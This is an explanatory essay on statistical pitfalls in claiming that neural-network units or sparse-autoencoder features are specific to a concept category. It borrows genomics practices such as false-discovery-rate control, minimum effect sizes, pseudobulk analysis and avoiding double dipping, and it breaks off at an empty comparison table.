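# Statistical pitfalls in claiming that a model's features are specific to a concept category

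## What it means to call a feature specific to a category

Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside neural networks to explain how the networks produce their outputs. Many of their published results claim that certain components of a network are specific to a category, such as French, reasoning or positive sentiment. To find these components, researchers usually test thousands or even millions of candidates against labelled data and report the ones that stand out, but some will stand out by luck. Geneticists face the same problem when they compare thousands of genes between groups of samples, and they have standards for the expected share of false discoveries and for the size of a difference as well as its existence. Before anyone can apply those standards to a neural network, they need to establish what is being claimed, because "specific" can mean at least four different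 things.

### Neurons, activations and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. Each neuron in a layer computes one number, called its activation on that input. Researchers say a neuron fires when its activation is above zero. Image classifiers work the same way, with pixels in place of tokens.

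Most neurons stand for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It also cites an image network in which one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts.

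If that is right, the thing to look for is the combinations, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding them. It is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the activations $\mathbf{x}$ of a layer as a sum:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is a non-negative number giving the strength of direction $i$ on this input. Each $f_i$ is a feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the $f_i$, and the penalty drives most of them to exactly zero on any given token. The dictionary can have far more directions than the layer has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues,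 2024) applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

Neurons and features can be treated alike statistically, since each gives one number per input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls anything that does this a "unit", a convenient word when the difference between neurons and features doesn't matter.

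### The usual search

An SAE's features come without labels. To find the ones that belong to a category, researchers collect texts from the category and other texts for comparison, run both sets through the model, and record every feature's activations. They score each feature, for example by the difference between its average activation on the two sets, and keep the highest-scoring ones, such as the top ten or the top one per cent. They then read the passages that activate each of these features most strongly and name the feature.

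*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes this kind of selection from the top of a ranking in work on steering (changing a model's output by changing its activations) and finds it suboptimal for that purpose. The method has other weaknesses as evidence of specificity. It returns ten units whether or not ten are specific to the category. Whoever names a unit also sees the inputs that activated it most strongly, which are the most favourable evidence for the name.

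### Four claims that share a word

In the weakest sense, a feature found in a search for French can be called specific to French if it shows *association*, meaning that its average activity differs between the French texts and the comparison texts. To support this claim, a study needs to measure the feature on enough independent texts and find a difference larger than chance would produce among as many units as it tested. Association establishes little, since a feature that fires on accented letters or on all Romance languages would also qualify.

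*Selectivity* is the stronger claim that the unit responds much more to the category than to each of the alternatives. The strength of the evidence for it depends almost entirely on which alternatives the researchers tried. Templeton and colleagues chose them well for a feature that fired on a misspelt variable name in Python code. The feature also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages but not on a misspelling in ordinary English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. It fired on division by zero too, so "typos in code" was too narrow a name, and they settled on "code error".

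*Exclusivity* is the claim that the unit responds to the category and to nothing else. No finite test can establish it. If a unit stays at zero on $n$ randomly chosen inputs from outside the category, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fires on fewer than about $3/n$ of such inputs. Even after 3,000 inputs with no firing, the unit could still fire on about one in a thousand. A claim of exclusivity therefore needs a very large and varied sample of inputs from outside the category, and a small matched comparison set is not enough.

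A unit can come close to all of this and still not affect what the model does. *Causal role* is a separate claim that requires intervening on the unit, because records of when it fires can't support it. In an ablation, researchers remove the unit's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, and observe what changes. In steering, they force its activation up or down. The causal role is specific to the category only if the intervention changes the model's behavior more on the category than on other material, and if this change is larger than the same intervention on randomly chosen units would cause.

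The tokens a feature responds to can differ greatly from its effect on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature in Google's Gemma 2 models that fires strongly on tokens such as "primary". Increasing its activation did not steer the text meaningfully, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". Features that scored high on a separate measure of their effect on the output steered much better.

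### Precision, recall and how common the category is

Precision is the share of a unit's firings that fall on the category. Recall is the share of the category on which the unit fires. A unit that fires only on one rare French word has perfect precision for French but almost no recall. A unit that fires on every token has perfect recall for French and every other category.

A feature's precision depends partly on how much of the data belongs to the category. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of category tokens and 1% of all others. In a balanced test with 1,000 tokens of each kind, it fires correctly 900 times and falsely 10 times, so its precision is 900/910, or about 99%. In 100,000 tokens of text where the category makes up 1%, the same feature fires on 900 of the 1,000 category tokens and 990 of the 99,000 others. Its precision is then 900/1,890, or about 48%, which means that more than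 half of its firings are on tokens outside the category.

| Category's share of the text | Correct firings per 100,000 tokens | False firings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |

In general, with recall $r$, a false-firing rate $q$ and a category share $\pi$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + q(1-\pi)}$$

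When the category is 1% of the text, solving this for $q$ shows that the feature can fire on at most about one in 11,000 of the other tokens if it is to keep 99% precision. A balanced test with a thousand comparison tokens is too small to measure a rate that low.

These terms are easy to confuse because their definitions vary. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), "specificity" means the likelihood that the concept is present given that the feature fires, which is precision, and "sensitivity" means recall. In medicine and signal detection, specificity means the share of inputs outside the category on which the detector stays off. By that definition, the feature above has a specificity of 99% in any text, including the text where its precision is 48%. Oikarinen and colleagues swap precision and recall because they treat the concept as the predictor and the activation as the thing to predict.

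Rarity also makes many of the scores that researchers use to rank units unreliable. Oikarinen and colleagues paired units with their best-matching labels, corrupted the labels, and checked whether each of 18 scores fell as it should. In one test they deleted half of the labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the other they added as many false labels as there were true ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. The share of a unit's strongest inputs that carry the label, which is what one measures by reading top examples, never fell when they added false labels. A unit for pets, for example, gets a perfect score as an "animal" unit because every dog and cat that activates it is an animal. The difference in average activation had the opposite fault, falling in only about 60% of cases when they deleted half of the labels.

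Five of the scores passed both tests, including plain correlation and the F1-score, which combines precision and recall. The others failed mainly because of imbalance. In a theoretical version of the test, every score except the top-examples one detected the false labels on units that fire on more than a tenth of inputs, but the failing scores missed them on units that fire less often, as SAE features are designed to do.

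### "Object detectors" in image networks

Researchers studying image classifiers faced these problems well before anyone trained an SAE on a chatbot. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues looked for units that detect objects. They collected the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly and asked people what the images showed. They counted a unit as a lamp detector if more than 75% of its images showed a lamp.

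Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used a class-selectivity score modelled on ones from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class where that mean is highest, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation across all the other classes. The score is 0 for a unit with the same mean on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one class.

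A score of exactly 1 therefore does indicate exclusivity on the images tested, but a score just below 1 can conceal a strong response to another class. A score of 0.9 means only that the top class's mean activation is 19 times the mean for all other classes combined, and that combined mean can be low even if one of those classes nearly matches the top one. In a network with 1,000 classes, a unit with a mean activation of 10 on one class, 9 on a second and zero on the other 998 scores 0.998, even though it responds almost equally to the first two.

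Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared these measures on AlexNet, an early image network, using the 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly. Of the 2,239 units they sampled in one layer, 1,487 had a class-selectivity score above 0.9. Fourteen units in that layer also had a precision above 0.9 on their top 60 images, well above the 2015 threshold for an object detector.

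Precision among a unit's 60 strongest images does not measure how the unit responds to the rest. One unit had a precision of 0.98, since 59 of those 60 images showed Monarch butterflies, and a class-selectivity score of 0.92. But the photographs included 1,241 Monarch butterflies, so the unit's recall at that cut-off was only 5%, and it did not fire at all on 72 of them.

A lower threshold catches more butterflies, but also many more images of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for each unit's best threshold using informedness, which is recall plus the share of other images that stay below the threshold, minus one. The highest score, 0.91 out of a possible 1, came from another unit for Monarch butterflies. Yet for every unit, at least 96% of the images above its best threshold belonged to other classes. Both results are possible because so few of the images show Monarch butterflies.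 About 720,000 show something else, so a false-firing rate of just 1% brings in 7,200 wrong images, nearly six times the number of Monarch butterfly images.

No unit separated its class cleanly from the rest. The closest unit ranked 8% of its class above every other image. Gale and colleagues grant that the meaning of "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One reasonable standard they offer is that a detector should have a threshold that gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. That standard is severe for a class that makes up 0.2% of the data, but the units fail it by a wide margin. They are still associated with their classes and somewhat selective for them. The butterfly unit, for example, probably responds to some visual property that is more common in Monarch butterflies than elsewhere.

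The evidence on whether selective units play a causal role is mixed. Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity score. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, close to zero. In a network for small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage, though this was mostly due to the early layers. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) likewise reports that, in a fully trained ResNet-50 (a deeper image network), ablating class-selective neurons reduced accuracy less than ablating random ones.

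Overall accuracy, however, can hide effects on individual categories. Gale and colleagues cite a 2018 ablation study in which removing the most selective units tended to hurt recognition of the corresponding categories more than of others, as expected if those units have a category-specific role. Redundancy also makes single-unit ablation hard to interpret. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that removing one unit does little if several carry the same information. They avoided this problem by training networks under a penalty against selective units. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results showed that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes makes them worse.

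### The specificity rubric in *Scaling Monosemanticity*

Templeton and colleagues, working on Claude 3 Sonnet, were explicit about what they wanted to show for a feature: that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that forcing the feature changes the output to match. They called the first of these specificity. An abstract concept has no fixed list of tokens to check against, so they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade the text on which a feature fired:

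- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: it is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the spot where it fired.
- 2: it is loosely related to that spot, or related to the text close by.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the text on which it fired.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" sampled roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain science. It chose the four for their straightforward interpretations and did not present them as typical. In a separate comparison, randomly chosen features received higher grades than randomly chosen neurons.

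Strong activations of the four features got high grades, and weak ones did worse. The bridge feature, for instance, activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique based on reading the published graph by eye, estimates that the name fits fewer than 10% of that feature's activations, and that at the median activation the grader judged the text irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that low grades for weak activations matter less because the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. That is a fair point, but the name still holds only above some threshold, and a monitor that raised an alarm whenever a "code error" feature was active at all would raise many false alarms.

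Holding the bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation led the model to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can cause output that matches its name, though at a strength it did not reach in the sampled text.

The rubric is in effect a graded measure of precision, and it largely avoids the base-rate problem because the activations came from the SAE's own training text rather than a balanced test set. It does not measure recall, because the sample excludes passages about the bridge on which the feature stayed at zero. Templeton and colleagues reported that sensitivity was hard to measure rigorously. They ran one basic check, on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, and the feature fired strongly each time.

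Two months later, a team at Anthropic tried to improve on this. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text from 0 to 10 for relevance to each concept, and looked at the snippets rated 9 or higher. The bridge came up too rarely to test. The other three features stayed at zero on most of the text about their own concepts. For example, the brain-science feature did not activate on a passage about what stops nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue, and the tourist-attractions feature did not activate on a description of Angkor Wat. The team described the result as preliminary.

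Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, got a milder result on a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, using a test that ignored the features' names. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages on which it had fired, asked for ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of the new passages made the feature fire. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The 6% is probably too low, because they had already excluded nearly four-fifths of the features they sampled, either for being too rare or for failing on shortened versions of their own examples.

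The results from Anthropic and from Tian and colleagues are compatible if most features reliably detect something narrower than their names suggest. For example, the brain-science feature's strongest examples are mostly people recommending neuroscience books and courses to one another, so it may be a good detector of such recommendations.

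## How genomics tests whether a gene differs between groups

Cells use a gene by copying it into RNA, so the amount of RNA from a gene, called its expression, shows how active the gene is. RNA sequencing (RNA-seq) measures the expression of every gene at once by counting RNA fragments. A differential-expression analysis compares these counts between two groups of samples, such as tumours and healthy tissue, to find genes whose activity differs. Geneticists have already made and documented most of the statistical mistakes possible in a search for category-specific features.

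### From a table of counts to a volcano plot

The analysis starts from a table of fragment counts, with a row for each gene and a column for each sample. The sequencing machine reads more fragments from some samples than from others, so the analyst first normalises the columns, rescaling them to make them comparable. In *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Genomics*, Gupta (2025) demonstrates a simple version of the other steps on simulated data with 10,000 genes and two groups of ten samples. He takes the logarithm of each count and compares the groups one gene at a time with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the samples by the gene's expression and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Many laboratories instead use specialised programs such as DESeq2 and edgeR, which fit a statistical model to the counts and pool information about variability across genes. The pooling helps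 when each group has only a few samples.

Each gene gets a fold change and a p-value. The fold change is the ratio of the gene's average expression in the two groups, usually given as a base-2 logarithm, so that 1 means a doubling and −1 a halving. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the gene's expression does not really differ between the groups. The chance that a finding is false also depends on how many of the tested genes really differ, so it can be far higher than 1% even when the p-value is 0.01.

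A volcano plot shows both numbers for every gene, with the log fold change on the horizontal axis and −log₁₀(p) on the vertical axis. A gene with p = 0.001 sits at height 3. Most genes lie near the bottom centre, and the others spread upwards to either side. Genes in the top corners have large differences that chance is unlikely to explain. A gene near the top centre has a tiny but precisely measured difference, while one low down and far to the side has a large difference that may be noise. Interpretability researchers who rank features by their difference in average activation use only the equivalent of the horizontal axis.

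### Correcting for thousands of tests

Suppose a researcher tests 16,384 features, a common size for an SAE's dictionary, and none of them is related to the category. Each has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, so about 819 will pass. If 200 of the features do respond to the category and the test detects 80% of them, the researcher will find 160 real features and about 809 false ones, so 83% of the "significant" features will be false.

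The strictest remedy is to control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so for 16,384 tests, 0.05 becomes about 0.000003. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and rejects at least as many hypotheses. It compares the smallest of $G$ p-values with $0.05/G$, the next with $0.05/(G-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

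This is often too strict for a search meant to find leads. *The LO-BaFL method and ALS microarray expression analysis* describes a study of the nerve disease ALS that compared two classes of 11 samples each. No gene was significant after the Bonferroni correction, whereas controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) at 5% left 87 probes, the short pieces of DNA that measure individual genes. In a smaller trial with six samples per class, the Bonferroni correction had almost no chance of leaving any gene significant. An exact rank-sum test on two groups of six cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/924, or about 0.002, even if every sample in one group ranks above every sample in the other.

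The usual way to control the FDR is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The analyst sorts the $G$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{\alpha k}{G}$$

where $\alpha$ is the FDR they are willing to accept. They then declare the $k$ smallest p-values significant. The reasoning is that a cut-off at $p_{(k)}$ should let through at most about $G \times p_{(k)}$ false positives. Dividing by $k$, the number of tests that pass, gives the estimated share that are false, and the rule keeps this share at or below $\alpha$.

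Here are ten made-up p-values with $\alpha$ = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | Bonferroni, Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 2 | 0.0019 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | Bonferroni, Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
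| 5 | 0.0270 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.0290 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 7 | 0.0480 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | none |
| 8 | 0.2100 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | none |
| 9 | 0.4500 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | none |
| 10 | 0.7800 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | none |

Without correction, seven p-values would pass. Bonferroni keeps two, Holm three and Benjamini-Hochberg six. The fifth p-value is above its own cut-off but passes because the sixth is below its cut-off. With a threshold of 0.029, we expect at most 10 × 0.029 = 0.29 false positives among the six findings, or 4.8% of them.

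The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive correlation between them. Features can also be correlated in other ways, but the Benjamini-Yekutieli version holds under any dependence. It divides each cut-off by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/G$, which is about 10.3 for 16,384 tests. Storey's method gains some power by estimating how many of the tested genes do not differ. P-values for such genes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if 8,000 p-values exceed 0.5, about 16,000 genes probably do not differ. Researchers can also control the FDR with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the variables used to estimate how often a method selects irrelevant ones.

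An FDR of 5% applies to a whole list, on average. If 100 features pass, perhaps five are false, but the procedure doesn't identify which five. The 5% also doesn't carry over to a hand-picked part of the list, so someone who keeps only the dozen features with the most striking top examples has no guarantee about how many of those are false.

### Why geneticists also demand a minimum effect

Correcting for multiple tests limits false positives, but it doesn't filter out real differences that are too small to matter. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* argues that a fold change of exactly zero is implausible for many, perhaps most, genes, because the processes that regulate genes are interconnected. With enough samples, even a tiny change becomes statistically significant.

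Schurch, Schofield and colleagues (2016), in *How many biological replicates are needed in an RNA-seq experiment*, grew 48 separate cultures of normal yeast and 48 of a mutant lacking one gene. After they discarded poor-quality samples, 42 normal and 44 mutant samples remained. Using most of the 11 programs they tried, they found significant differences between the two groups in 60% to 75% of the 7,126 yeast genes. A list that long does little to help identify which genes matter most in the mutant.

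Geneticists therefore require a minimum fold change as well, and they have two ways to impose it. The simpler is to filter afterwards. *Engineering the auxin-inducible degron system for tunable in vivo control*, for example, applied a corrected p-value threshold of 0.0001 and then dropped any effect between 0.66-fold and 1.5-fold. The other way is to build the minimum into the test. The TREAT method does this, and *Statistical analysis of differential gene expression relative to a fold change threshold* explains the change it makes: the hypothesis to be rejected becomes a whole range of small fold changes, where an ordinary test has only zero. *Topconfects* gives the formula:

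$$p(e) = \left[1 - F\!\left(\frac{|x| - e}{s}\right)\right] + \left[1 - F\!\left(\frac{|x| + e}{s}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the estimated log fold change, $s$ is its standard error (the typical size of its sampling error), $e$ is the minimum, and $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the t distribution. When $e = 0$, this is an ordinary two-sided t-test.

Suppose a gene has an estimated log₂ fold change of 0.70 (1.62-fold) with a standard error of 0.10. A test against zero gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹² if the study is large, and the gene also passes a 1.5-fold filter. But the estimate is only 1.15 standard errors above log₂(1.5), which is 0.585, so the TREAT p-value is about 0.13. The data are convincing evidence that the gene differs between the groups, but not that it differs by more than 1.5-fold.

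Filtering genes by estimated fold change ignores the uncertainty in those estimates. *From reads to genes to pathways*, a guide to edgeR, warns that applying an FDR cut-off and a fold-change cut-off together fails to control the FDR and tends to favour weakly expressed genes. *edgeR v4* gives much the same warning. Weakly expressed genes have noisier fold changes, so more of them pass the cut-off by chance. The guide describes an analysis that found more than 5,000 significant genes and then tested whether their changes exceeded 1.5-fold. DESeq2 also has a built-in threshold test, but the user still has to choose the threshold. *Transcriptional immune suppression and up-regulation of double-stranded DNA damage and repair repertoires*, a tumour study, set it at only 1.1-fold.

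The right measure of effect for a feature depends on the claim. Fold change works badly when a feature is almost always off, because dividing by an average near zero makes a trivial difference look enormous. Cohen's d, the difference between the averages in standard deviations, can make a rare but selective feature look weak. A feature that fires on one category prompt in a hundred, always with the same strength, and never on other prompts has a d of only 0.14. A minimum of d = 0.5 would exclude it even though its precision is perfect. Minimums for precision and recall make more sense for such a feature.

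### An index of tissue specificity

A fold change compares two groups, but many claims of specificity involve more. Geneticists who want to know whether a gene is specific to one tissue often use the index tau:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{x_{max}}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the gene's average expression in tissue $i$, $x_{max}$ is the highest of these averages and $N$ is the number of tissues. A gene with equal expression everywhere scores 0, and a gene active in a single tissue scores 1. If a gene has an expression of 8 in the liver, 2 in the kidney and 0 in the brain and muscle, tau is (0 + 0.75 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.92.

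The same formula works for a feature's average activation on texts in different languages. Like the class-selectivity score for image networks, though, it can be high even when the feature also responds strongly to a second category. A feature that averages 10 on French, 9 on Spanish and 0 on three other languages has a tau of 0.78, and adding 15 more languages on which it never fires raises this to 0.95. Tau also doesn't account for sample size, so a feature that fired only once in the whole experiment gets the maximum score of 1.

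### How many samples a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. To compare two averages, the number of independent items needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{power})^2}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference in standard deviations and $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $q$. For 80% power and a single test at 0.05, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. After a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 tests, the 1.96 becomes 4.67.

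| Difference (d) | Items per group, one test | Items per group, Bonferroni over 16,384 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 243 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 1,518 |

So even the strictest standard correction increases the number of items needed less than fourfold. That increase is a serious burden when the items are patients, but rarely when they are prompts.

Testing rare features takes many more prompts. By the same $3/n$ arithmetic that limits claims of exclusivity, a researcher needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one firing of a feature that fires on one prompt in 1,000. But one firing can't show that the feature is related to the category. With two groups of equal size, an unrelated feature is equally likely to fire in either, so the chance that all of its $k$ firings land in the same group is about $2 \times (1/2)^k$. This falls below 0.05 at six firings,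 and below the Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 tests at 20. Testing a feature that fires on one category prompt in 1,000 would therefore take about 20,000 category prompts, even if the feature never fires on anything else.

Genomics researchers usually choose a sample size based on their budget. *A survey of best practices for RNA-seq data analysis* gives three replicates per group as the minimum for any statistical inference. Schurch and colleagues repeatedly drew small subsets from their unusually large yeast experiment, usually 100 times for each size, and compared the genes that each program found in them with those it had found in the full data. With three replicates, nine of the 11 programs found only 20% to 40% of the genes they had found in the full data. They found more than 85% of the genes that changed more than fourfold, but needed more than 20 replicates to find 85% of all the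 genes. Schurch and colleagues recommend at least six replicates, and at least 12 for a study in which small changes matter.

These figures are probably optimistic, since yeast cultures in a laboratory vary far less than people or mice. The nine programs kept their false discoveries near or below 5% at every sample size, so the main problem with small samples was missed genes. The low rate of false discoveries depends on the replicates being independent.

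### Counting cells as if they were animals

RNA-seq can now measure individual cells, and an experiment on six mice may yield 20,000 of them. Cells from one mouse share its genes, its history and the way the laboratory handled it, so they resemble one another. Treating them as 20,000 independent observations is pseudoreplication. The design effect measures how much this matters:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

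where $m$ is the number of observations in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Tokens from one text are correlated, like cells from one mouse. Suppose a researcher has 50 French texts of 200 tokens each, and a feature's activations on tokens from the same text have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about 478 independent ones. Doubling the length of every text raises this only to 489. Even with much longer texts, the total can't exceed 50/0.1 = 500 independent tokens unless the researcher adds more texts.

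Correcting for multiple tests does not solve this problem. If the comparison texts have the same structure, a test that ignores the clustering underestimates the standard error by a factor of √20.9, or about 4.6. About 67% of unrelated features would then pass at 0.05, and about 31%, or around 5,000 of 16,384, would pass even the Bonferroni threshold.

In *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021) showed how common and damaging this mistake is. They collected 18 datasets in which researchers had measured the same kind of cells both individually and in bulk, and used the bulk results to judge 14 methods of analysing the individual cells. The six best methods all added up the measurements from each animal's or person's cells, then compared these totals, called pseudobulks. When they ran these six methods on individual cells,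 or on totals from random groups of cells, the advantage disappeared.

They also tested the methods on data with no real difference between groups. They took only the untreated control samples from 14 studies, split them at random into two groups and ran the usual comparison. Methods that compared individual cells systematically produced too many false positives, including hundreds of genes in one dataset. In simulations, adding animals reduced false discoveries, but adding cells increased them.

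In a final experiment, they compared cells from mice with and without spinal cord injuries and checked 19 genes with a separate laboratory technique. A pseudobulk method had picked six of the genes, and the Wilcoxon test on individual cells had picked the other 13. The laboratory technique confirmed five of the six pseudobulk genes and three of the 13 Wilcoxon genes.

*Kernel-based testing for single-cell differential analysis* argues that bulk measurements are a biased standard for judging methods. They record only averages, so they favour pseudobulk methods and miss genes that differ in other ways, such as in their spread. This is a fair criticism of the ranking of the 14 methods, but it doesn't apply to the comparisons between random groups of controls. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions* tested 18 methods and also found that naive single-cell methods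 give many false positives when the data come from several subjects. The main alternative to pseudobulks is mixed models, which estimate the variation within and between subjects separately. Pseudobulks did better than mixed models in both that benchmark and *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods* (Murphy and Skene, 2022). For a model's feature, the equivalent of a pseudobulk is one number per text, such as the feature's average or maximum activation.

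### False positives in large samples

A study with many independent samples can still reach wrong conclusions if its statistical model does not fit the data. Li, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, ran DESeq2 and edgeR on 13 datasets of 100 to 1,376 human samples. One dataset had 109 tumour samples, 51 taken before immunotherapy and 58 during it. DESeq2 flagged 144 genes as differing between the two groups and edgeR flagged 319, but only 36 genes were on both lists.

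To see how many of these might be false, Li and colleagues shuffled the "before" and "during" labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. Any gene found under shuffled labels is a false positive. DESeq2 found more genes in the shuffled data than in the real data in 85% of the shuffles, and edgeR did so in 79%. Of the 319 genes edgeR found in the real data, 194 also appeared in at least half of the shuffles. Genes with large fold changes were more likely to reappear, so requiring a minimum fold change would not have removed them. Li and colleagues trace the problem to a few extreme values that the programs' model of the counts does not allow for.

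They advised using the Wilcoxon test in studies with more than about eight samples per group, because it uses only ranks, so extreme values have little influence on it. Hejblum, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations*, point out that one of the comparisons behind this advice used raw data for the Wilcoxon test and normalised data for every other method. The Wilcoxon test also exceeded its target FDR when given the same normalised data. Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods*, found that capping extreme values substantially reduced the false positives from DESeq2 and edgeR.

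The original team replied in *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2024). They conceded that the comparison was unfair but still favoured the Wilcoxon test after redoing it. They also reported that capping did not control the FDR in new simulations. Researchers still dispute which test is best, but not the label-shuffling result, and Hejblum and colleagues say they share the concern about DESeq2 and edgeR.

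Feature activations are mostly zero with occasional large values, so a standard model may also fit them badly. Shuffling the labels is an easy check that assumes very little about how the activations are distributed. But the researcher has to shuffle the labels of whole texts, because shuffling them token by token would break up the clusters and hide any pseudoreplication.

The Wilcoxon test did badly in Squair and colleagues' study but well, at least by some measures, in Li and colleagues' study, mainly because Squair's team applied it to cells and Li's team applied it to samples from people.

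### Double dipping

Biologists often don't know in advance which cell types a sample contains, so they let an algorithm group cells with similar expression into clusters, then test which genes differ between the clusters. Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, call this double dipping, because biologists use the same data to define the groups and to test them. They simulated 500 cells with five genes, all drawn from one distribution, and had an algorithm split the cells into two clusters. All five genes had small p-values. The algorithm makes the clusters as different as it can, so a difference between them isn't evidence of two cell types. As *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes, a clustering algorithm returns groups even from a uniform population, much as a quota threshold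 always returns some features.

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found the same in real data. They clustered 600 immune cells of a single type into three groups. An ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of groups. They then corrected for the clustering by comparing each difference only with differences that could arise in datasets that produce the same clusters. The corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. In a mixture of three cell types, the corrected p-values stayed below 10⁻²⁷, so the correction did not erase every difference.

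To avoid using the same data for both clustering and testing, Neufeld and colleagues propose splitting each count at random into two parts, one for clustering and one for testing. The two parts are independent if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events. Clustering half of the cells and testing the other half does not solve the problem, because assigning the test cells to clusters still uses their expression.

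Double dipping also happens without clustering, when researchers pick the best of many candidates and measure it on the data they used to pick it. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated this in *Inference conditional on selection* with 90% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 90% of the time. When no candidate had a real effect, the interval for the selected candidate contained the true value in less than 1% of 2,000 simulated datasets. When the effects were strong, it did so 89% of the time, because the selected candidate then usually did have the largest true effect.

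This form of double dipping can affect any search for features. Suppose a researcher tests 16,384 features unrelated to language on 50 French and 50 English prompts. If the features are independent and roughly normally distributed, the best one will have a Cohen's d of about 0.8 by chance, which is conventionally a large effect. On new prompts, its d would be around zero. Splitting the data does work here because the labels are known in advance, so the researcher can choose features on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Splitting doesn't help if the label comes from the feature itself. Someone who reads a feature's top passages, names it "book recommendations" and then counts how many of those passages recommend books has the same problem as the biologist testing clusters.

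### From genes to features

| Genomics | Interpretability |
|---|---|
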